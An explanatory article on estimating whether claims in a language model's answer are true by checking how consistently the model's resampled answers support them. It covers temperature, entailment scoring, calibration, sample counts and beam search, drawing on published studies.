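# Self-evaluation of language model claims using sampled generations

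## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Self-evaluation by sampling estimates whether a statement in a language model's answer is true, using only more text from the same model. (A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Someone gives the model the same prompt several more times and checks how many of the new answers support the statement. The statement gets a high score if nearly all of them do, and a low score if the answers vary widely. Because the method doesn't rely on outside sources, it can be used where no reference work exists. Its limit is that agreement among a model's answers is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the world.

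### True and false in the same answer

A reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" is right or wrong as a whole, but a biography may contain twenty-five separate statements, most of them right, with nothing in the prose to mark the wrong ones. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues had five models write biographies, then used a language model to compare each statement with the person's Wikipedia article. Between 65% and 79% of the statements were correct, depending on the model, but only 35% to 53% of whole sentences were, because one wrong date makes a whole sentence wrong. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which dropped subjective statements but kept every sentence. *FActScore* (2023), an earlier scheme for grading text fact by fact, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported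 facts. The problem seems to be worse for obscure subjects. In *IUQ* (2026), models fabricated more, and mixed fabrication with fact more often, on a set made up mainly of lesser-known people's biographies than on a set about popular topics.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they still make them. On real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, OpenAI counted 4.5% of claims as incorrect for its 2025 model gpt-5-thinking, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 1% for well-documented topics even without browsing, and therefore introduces a harder test with 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still failed on about 30% of items, and the same model without search failed on 60%. But outside the programming questions, a claim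 fails if the source the model cites for it does not exist or does not support it, so some of the failed claims may well be true.

Part of the problem is that models guess when they don't know the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Readers cannot tell a guess from a well-learned fact just by reading it, so the method uses sampling to try to distinguish them.

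The obvious alternative is to check each statement against a source, but this requires a source and takes time even when there is one. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers. Automatic checkers that search the web are faster, but Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) point out in *SelfCheckGPT* that a database can be used to check only the facts it contains, and there may be no page about a minor local figure.

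### The procedure in outline

The *main response* is the answer being checked, and the *samples* are other answers to the same prompt. The full procedure has six steps.

1. **Sample.** Put the prompt to the model again several times, with random variation switched on. Bouchard and colleagues drew 10 samples per question and Manakul and colleagues drew 20.
2. **Split.** Break the main response into *claims*, short statements that make sense on their own. A language model usually does the rewriting.
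3. **Retrieve.** For each claim, find the sentences in each sample that bear on it. A common tool is BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Some versions skip this step and pass on the whole sample.
4. **Judge.** Decide, one sample at a time, whether the text supports the claim. Either a specialised classifier or a second prompt to a language model can do this.
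5. **Aggregate.** Average the judgements over all the samples. The result is the claim's *consistency score*, a number between 0 and 1.
6. **Recalibrate.** Take a collection of claims that people have already marked true or false, and use it to fit a function that turns raw scores into probabilities.

Only the last step needs outside facts. It is unnecessary for ranking claims from most to least doubtful, and many published versions leave it out. Bouchard and colleagues also describe a further stage that combines the claims' scores into a single score for the whole answer.

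### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose that at $T = 1$ three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.66, and raising it to 2 lowers the first to 0.42. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and by convention a temperature of zero means always choosing that token. Repeating the prompt at that setting would give much the same answer each time, which is useless for this purpose.

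Manakul and colleagues use two unfinished sentences to explain why the variation is informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many occupations. Several sampled continuations of the first sentence will therefore mostly agree, while those of the second will not.

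The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, varies in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for generating diverse answers. The main response can have its own temperature; Manakul and colleagues generated theirs at 0 and their samples at 1. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperatures, so a lower temperature makes an answer more repeatable but not noticeably truer.

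Chatbot users see the same variation in ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers stayed consistent, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Answers given weeks apart can also differ because the company has updated the product or the news has changed. Those explanations mostly don't apply to self-evaluation, where the samples come from one version of one model.

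### Claims and entailment

A claim must be either true or false, and a reader must be able to judge it without the surrounding text. "She was born there in 1931" doesn't qualify until the person and place are named. Claims are close to what fact-checking research calls atomic facts, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines as short statements containing a single piece of information. *FActScore* extracts such facts from an answer and checks each against a knowledge source. Self-evaluation also extracts claims, but checks them against the model's own samples instead.

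A sample *supports* a claim if the claim follows from the sample. Two samples rarely phrase anything the same way, so the usual tool for judging support is a natural language inference model, or *NLI model*, rather than word matching. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Here the premise is the sample (or a few sentences of it) and the hypothesis is the claim.

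Entailment depends on which statement is the premise. "Born in Leeds in 1931" entails "born in 1931", but the reverse does not hold. An NLI model also doesn't check whether the premise is true. It would accept that "Paris is the capital of Spain" entails "Spain's capital is Paris". Any connection between support and truth therefore has to come from the samples.

### A running example

A user asks a model for a short biography of Ada Morrow, an invented person, and the main response contains the claim "Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931". Five samples for the same prompt are as follows.

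| Sample | What it contains about her birth |
|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Leeds in 1931 |
| 2 | Born in Leeds in 1931 |
| 3 | Born in York in 1931 |
| 4 | Only that she grew up in Leeds |
| 5 | Nothing |

Samples 1 and 2 are easy to judge. Sample 3 agrees about the year but contradicts the place, so it contradicts the claim as a whole. A stricter splitter would have divided the claim in two, and sample 3 would then support one part and contradict the other. Sample 4 is consistent with the claim and is weak evidence for it, since many people grow up where they were born, but the claim does not follow from it. Sample 5 could mean that the model has no stable information about her birth, or just that this biography started with her career. Versions of the method differ on how much samples 3, 4 and 5 should count against the claim.

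### Calibration and discrimination

A good score has two separate properties. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 70% of claims that score 0.7 should be true. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' values. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

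A score can be well calibrated without separating correct claims from errors, or the reverse. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues graded, 72% of the claims by Gemini 2.5 Flash were correct. If every claim received a score of 0.72, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. Conversely, halving every value of a calibrated score that ranks claims well would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the scores would then understate how likely the claims are to be correct.

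A ranking of claims is enough for deleting the least reliable third of an answer, but before telling a doctor that a claim has a 90% chance of being right, someone has to check that about 90% of claims with that score are right. Raw consistency scores from the aggregation step are better at ranking than at calibration. Across ten combinations of model and question set, the best scoring method in Bouchard and colleagues' tests reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, which is useful but far from perfect. Few of the methods got the average gap between score and observed frequency of correct claims below ten percentage points.

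### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

The easier of the two alternatives to measuring agreement among samples is to ask the model how confident it is. Its answer, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", is its *verbalized confidence*. This takes one short follow-up prompt and works with any chatbot. Bouchard and colleagues included it as a baseline. It ranked claims less well than comparing them with samples did, but better than a more elaborate method that turns each claim into a question and checks whether repeated answers match.

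The other rival method takes a probability directly from the model instead of asking the model to state one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it as *P(True)* in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt repeats a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A) at that point. Their largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above one half than they were overall.

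Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers. Kadavath and colleagues also got better judgements on short answers by first showing the model several of its own samples, which combines P(True) with agreement among samples. P(True) requires token probabilities, which companies that offer models over the internet do not always provide, whereas measuring agreement requires only the text of the samples.

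The agreement approach grew out of majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on the same problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their goal was better answers, but they also noticed that the share of runs agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely, so a narrow win was a sign that the answer might be wrong.

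Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers match. This is easy for short answers, such as two runs that both end in "18", but two biographies of the same person almost never match. Wang and colleagues wrote that voting could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Manakul and colleagues supplied several such measures the following year and applied them to passages GPT-3 had written about people, comparing every sentence of the main response with 20 samples. They acknowledged that one sentence can contain both true and false information, a problem that splitting the response into claims is meant to solve.

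## Why agreement between samples says something about truth

### Repeated facts and scattered guesses

Language models tend to give the same answer when they have learned a fact well and different answers when they are guessing. OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example from DeepSeek-V3. When asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, and their disagreement showed that the model was guessing. A person's birthday cannot be inferred from other facts about them, so a model that has not memorised it spreads its probability over many dates. With about 364 wrong dates available, two wrong guesses rarely match.

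Agreement between samples is informative when correct answers cluster together and wrong ones scatter (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*). However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that samples can share a misconception and so reinforce the same false conclusion.

So far this justifies only a ranking. The shares can be calibrated only if something in training ties how often a model gives an answer to how often that answer is true.

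### Grouping answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), gives the most developed account of the link between agreement and truth. It concerns *base models*, which have only been through pretraining (learning to predict the next token in a very large collection of text). Earlier work had shown that base models' next-token probabilities are usually well calibrated. That is enough to calibrate a model's confidence in its answer to a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, but not to an open question, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with separate probabilities.

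Nakkiran and colleagues deal with this by means of a *collapsing function* $B$, which maps each possible answer to a class of meaning. The probability of a class is the total probability of all the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible answer and $k$ a class. The model's prediction is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its *semantic confidence*. In practice, we estimate the probabilities by sampling answers. If 35 of 50 answers to a question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, 10 mean Sydney and 5 mean Melbourne, the prediction is Canberra and the estimated confidence is 0.7.

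The model is semantically calibrated if, across many questions, its semantic confidence matches how often its top answer is correct. A single question can't show whether a confidence of 0.7 was right.

### Why pretraining should calibrate the shares

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some large group of questions a model is 70% confident in its top answer but the top answer is right only 60% of the time. Let $q$ be the total probability of all the wordings of the top answer. The part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

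$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

This comes to 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q = 0.6$. The model could therefore lower its loss by moving a tenth of its probability from the top answer to the others, without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings. One rule ("when 70% confident, drop to 60%") covers the whole group, so the model would not need to learn anything about any particular question. An underconfident model could lower its loss by moving probability the other way. If pretraining captures all gains this easy, it should remove both overconfidence and underconfidence of this kind.

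The argument has three links, some more secure than others. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between loss and calibration by showing that, for any collapsing function, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss at most slightly.

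The link from training to loss is an assumption that a base model has already made every adjustment that is easy for it to learn. An earlier theorem supports a similar but weaker claim, roughly that training a somewhat larger network removes the gains a small one could express. Practice also gives the assumption some support, since developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People training image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves, which would explain why those classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident.

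The remaining link concerns which adjustments are easy, and here the proof covers only part of what the argument needs. A model writes one token at a time, so it cannot simply turn down "Canberra-type answers". It has to change the probability of its first token, then of the next, so that the total comes out right. For each candidate token $t$, the adjusted probability is

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\bigl[1 + (r-1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

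where $g(t)$ is the chance that an answer continuing with $t$ will end up in the top class, and $r$ is the factor applied to that class. Going from 70% to 60% takes $r \approx 0.64$. If the answer opens with "Canberra", $g$ is 1 and the token's weight falls to 0.64 of what it was. If it opens with "Sydney", $g$ is 0 and the weight stays the same. "The" could lead to either city, so with $g = 0.7$ its weight falls to 0.75.

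So the model needs $g$ at every step, including before the first word, and it needs its overall confidence to choose $r$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment if these quantities are available, but not that training finds that circuit. They tentatively expect a base model to be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it does not know which answer is correct.

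Even if every step of the argument holds, the result applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. Calibration also doesn't make a model accurate. OpenAI similarly argues that pretraining produces calibration, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, and uses this to show that base models must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. At best, its samples will disagree on the facts it gets wrong.

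### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, the latter consisting mainly of competition-level problems. Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. A program extracted the final answers to most of the mathematics problems. For the remaining questions, a language model shortened the answers and grouped those with the same meaning.

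Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters did well, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but doesn't require those answers to be correct.

Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much the configuration matters. The figures are smoothed calibration errors, which measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

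| Model and response style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if almost all the samples agree on an answer and that answer is almost always wrong. This is an extreme case, because the model had to answer competition problems without writing out any working. On the same problems, the instruction-tuned Mistral Large had errors between 0.19 and 0.31.

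Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to output the model's own final answers directly from a GSM8K question. The models were well calibrated where the add-on could closely imitate their spread of answers and poorly calibrated where it could not, as with the chain-of-thought configurations and the smallest model answering in sentences. This is a correlation over fifteen points from one model family, but the check is fairly demanding because training the add-on uses no information about which answers are correct.

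### Reasoning before answering

Chain of thought undermines the mechanism because the model cannot predict its final answer before it reasons. If it could, reasoning would add little. The model therefore cannot predict how changing the first token would shift the probability of each final answer, so the adjustment is no longer easy.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of confidence. Before reasoning, a model can at best estimate its chance of solving the problem, averaged over all the attempts it might make. After reasoning, it can estimate whether the particular answer it reached is correct. The researchers trained models to state both numbers, using the success rate over many attempts as the target for the first and the correctness of the single answer as the target for the second. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, this cut calibration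 error by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for only one number. The models state both numbers in their output, but agreement among samples is closer to the first, because it describes the question rather than any one chain of reasoning.

In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models became underconfident when they reasoned, though one might expect overconfidence. This results from how the test defines its terms. Accuracy is measured on the most common answer, and confidence is the share of samples that give it. Suppose that 30 of 50 chains of reasoning on a school mathematics problem reach the right number and the other 20 go wrong in different ways. The confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is correct. If most problems go like this, accuracy is close to 100% at a confidence of 0.6. Majority voting works for the same reason, since the errors are spread over different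 answers while the correct chains all give the same one.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as on the model.

### Training after pretraining

Almost nobody uses a base model directly. Developers first apply *post-training*, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with methods that reward preferred or correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the theory still applies to it. The theory's guarantees don't cover reward-based methods, which use other objectives.

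Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and the model gets one point for a correct answer. If it gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right, it averages $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points. If it always gives the likelier answer, it averages 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when all the samples agree on an answer that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

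Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In the November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the worse calibration specifically to reinforcement learning, but in the ICLR conference version they attribute it to instruction-tuning procedures more generally.

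Two papers from 2026 both found that instruction tuning makes models more overconfident, but they differ on the size of the effect. Across six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five such pairs and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Qwen3-8B gave 50 of these before tuning and 1,768 after. Across the five pairs, the count rose by a factor of 10 to 35.

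Those counts concern token probabilities, but Huang and colleagues also resampled each confident error ten times. In 68.4% of cases, the tuned models kept producing the same false name. They then measured how well *semantic entropy*, a score for how much the samples vary in meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to guessing, for tuned ones.

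Other measurements suggest that the 0.51 doesn't hold generally. If it did, sampling would be nearly useless on the models people actually use. In Yu and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA with an instruction-tuned Llama model, and the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested on biographies also ranked claims much better than chance. The results may differ partly because the resampling concentrated on answers the models had already given with near certainty. It also used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded unlikely tokens, both of which make samples agree more. The theory describes the model's distribution at temperature 1, so reading the share as a probability also calls for caution when the samples are drawn at a low temperature.

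Yu and colleagues also tested one part of post-training separately by training three models further with a reward for correct answers only. They then computed confidence from semantic entropy on four question sets. Average calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. A correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so it doesn't train the model to vary them. When they added a reward for correct samples that agreed and wrong samples that disagreed, average error fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. The calculation above predicts a larger effect from the correctness reward than they found. But the starting models already had errors of around 0.2, and a short extra round of training may not show the effect of a full one.

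The training method also changes the stage at which a reasoning model's confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies better probabilities for each token. They measured confidence from token probabilities rather than agreement between samples, but their work is relevant to whether a model can predict its own success.

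Before the reasoning began, the AUROC for predicting from confidence which problems a model would solve was 0.64 for the distilled model, 0.53 for the model with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.32 for the reinforcement-learned model. The last figure is well below chance, so that model was typically more confident on problems it went on to fail. At the end of the reasoning, however, voting among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised its accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% with a vote among all of them. The same restriction lowered the accuracy of the other two models by about five points each. By the later stages, the distilled model had become more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones.

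*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for overconfidence after distillation. In the versions studied, the teacher gets extra information, such as a worked solution, that the student will not have in use. The student learns to imitate the teacher's certainty without the evidence for it. The paper's mathematics implies that the student's answers should also become less varied, which would inflate agreement between samples, though the experiments measured stated confidence instead. On science questions, one form of distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.97 and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, so the gap narrowed but remained very large.

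### From short answers to claims in long ones

All of this theory and nearly all of these tests concern questions with one short answer, so applying the results to a claim inside a biography is an extrapolation.

The theorem allows any collapsing function, so one could sort the possible biographies of Ada Morrow into those that support "born in Leeds in 1931" and those that don't. But pretraining would then match the share of supporting samples to the share of real biographies that *state* the claim, which is not the same as the chance that the claim is true. For a short question like "Where was she born?", the two are nearly equal if the training text is mostly accurate, because any reply has to name a place. Biographies can omit details, so a true detail that most biographers leave out would appear in few samples and receive a low score.

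The requirement that a model can predict its own answer is also harder to meet for long answers. A model may well be able to predict which birthplace it will give before it writes the first word, but it is much less likely to be able to predict whether its fourth paragraph will mention a particular prize, since that depends on everything it writes first.

Some evidence suggests that calibration worsens as an answer gets longer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) used tasks where the correctness of every part of a long answer is known in advance. The calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of the answers to above 0.5 near the end. Agreement between samples may worsen less, because each sample is generated separately and need not repeat an early mistake in the main response. But most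 of the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tested on real biographies were poorly calibrated, so anyone who wants probabilities from long answers still needs labelled claims for recalibration.

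## Drawing the samples and splitting the answer into claims

### Choosing a temperature

Many setups generate the main response at temperature 0 and the samples at temperature 1, so the samples come from the model's own distribution. *IUQ* sampled at temperature 1 and extracted the claims at 0, since variation during extraction would only add noise.

The share of samples that give a particular answer depends on the temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that a lower temperature narrows the distribution and a higher one flattens it. If a single token decides between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, Canberra's expected share is 0.91 at temperature 0.5 and 0.59 at 1.5.

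Too little randomness hides uncertainty. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers that looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy performed steadily better with a Llama model as temperature rose. In one comparison, its score increased from 0.55 at temperature 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.77 at 1.4 (higher is better).

Too much randomness in sampling makes the answers disagree for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) explains this with a simple model of text generation. At each step a few tokens are proper and many are improper, and one improper token makes the next more likely. Randomness rises slowly with temperature up to a threshold, then rises sharply while the quality of the text drops. The best temperature for methods that combine several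 samples is near that threshold. Long answers are especially likely to contain an improper token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being improper, about a quarter of 300-token biographies will contain at least one, and at 1% nearly all of them will.

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, tried six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.7 on four combinations of model and question set, weighting the samples to offset the effect of temperature. The best temperature varied by combination (0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2), and 1.7 was worse than 1.0 in all four. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add noise, but its figures on 300 problems show no clear trend between 0.3 and 1.0.

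Temperature 1 is a sensible default, particularly for scores that will be read as probabilities. The chosen temperature should stay fixed, because a recalibration function fitted at one temperature may not work at another.

### How many samples are enough

If the model would support a claim in a fraction $p$ of all possible samples, the share observed in $m$ samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

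For $p = 0.7$, the standard error is 0.20 with five samples, 0.14 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. All five samples will support such a claim about one time in six, so unanimous support from five samples is weaker evidence than it looks. Ranking still works fairly well despite this noise, and Bouchard and colleagues found little improvement beyond five samples.

The share of supporting samples is right on average, but semantic entropy is underestimated because a small set of samples misses rare answers. An answer with a 5% probability is absent from ten samples 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared small sets with 100 samples and found that entropy was too low at the usual sizes. It proposes a correction for unseen meanings, which usually helps but overcorrects when a very rare answer appears early.

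The number of samples matters more for reasoning models because each sample includes a long chain of thought. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They tested three open models on 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions and had the models state their confidence in each answer. They generated ten samples per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them.

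The table compares three scores by AUROC. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Verbalized confidence is the average confidence stated in those samples. The combined score is the mean of the two.

| Subject area and score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, verbalized | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
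| Mathematics, combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering, agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science and engineering, verbalized | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science and engineering, combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, verbalized | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

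In all three areas, the combined score with two samples beat either score alone with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied on agreement, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores ranked questions differently at first and more alike as samples accumulated, which fits the shrinking gains. The weights hardly mattered as long as both scores counted.

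Agreement never matched verbalized confidence on these averages, but it scored higher on some subjects. With eight samples, it was well ahead in law (0.668 against 0.594) and on a small set of competition mathematics problems, and slightly ahead in physics and engineering. Del and colleagues also tried six ways of obtaining a confidence score, three of which had the model reread its whole chain of thought in a second pass. None of them helped as much as drawing one more sample and combining the scores.

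All of these questions had short answers. In Bouchard and colleagues' test on biographies, comparing claims with samples instead worked better than asking the model for its confidence. Combining the two may well help there too, but the model would have to state a separate confidence for every claim.

### Beam search instead of random sampling

Random sampling produces many duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions. When the answer was two to four tokens long, between 30% and 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% at eight tokens or more. Duplicates carry information, because the consistency score depends on how often an answer recurs. But someone with access to the model's token probabilities can compute an answer's probability directly instead of estimating it by counting.

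Their proposal is to use *beam search*, which builds several answers in parallel. At each step it extends every partial answer with possible next tokens and keeps only the $M$ most probable results. This yields $M$ different answers $b_1, \dots, b_M$ with known probabilities. The score is then a weighted average of how well each one agrees with the main response, $s(b_i)$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, s(b_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_j p(b_j)}$$

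Beam search removes the randomness of sampling but omits every answer outside the beam. Let $m$ be the total probability of the answers in the beam, and $\delta$ the difference in average agreement between answers inside and outside it. The error of beam search is $(1-m)\delta$. Random sampling with $M$ answers has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of agreement across the model's answers.

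Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search is always more accurate than random sampling when $m$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or 84% for ten answers. That threshold is too low, because the proof uses the largest possible $\sigma$ where it needs the smallest. Suppose the answers in the beam have 90% of the total probability and all agree with the main response, while all other answers disagree. The true agreement is 0.9 and the beam search estimate is 1, an error of 0.1, but ten random samples have a typical error of 0.095. Since $\sigma^2$ is at least $m(1-m)\delta^2$, a safe threshold is $M/(M+1)$, or 91% for ten answers.

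Only 22.7% of the trivia questions met even the 84% condition, so the evidence for beam search has to come from the experiments. These used six question sets and six models, and measured the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding at random and 1 if it works perfectly. With the plain agreement score, beam search raised the ratio for all six models, but by very different amounts. The ratio rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B. In a closer look at one model, three to five answers were enough to get most of the benefit.

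Beam search's advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, and Fadeeva and colleagues did not test long answers. Beam search is unlikely to suit biographies, because the ten most probable ones would probably differ by only a few words and together account for a tiny fraction of the total probability. Random sampling remains the better choice for long answers.

### Refusals and samples of uneven length

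Sometimes a sample contains only a statement that the model has no information about the person. *IUQ* left such samples out and lists this as a limitation. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for scoring long answers, reports results both with refusals excluded and with a penalty that gives each refused question an uncertainty of 1 and a factuality of 0. GPT-4 answered only 86.6% of the biography prompts, so the penalty lowered its average factuality from 80.8% to 72.4%. Four of the other five models never refused.

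Whether refusals count as non-support can decide a claim's score. If six of ten samples refuse and the other four support the claim, the score is 1.0 when refusals are excluded and 0.4 when they count as non-support. Counting them is usually better, because frequent "I don't know" answers suggest that the model is uncertain. Refusals on grounds of safety or privacy are the exception, because they have little to do with the model's knowledge. Reporting the number of refusals next to the score lets a reader tell the two situations apart.

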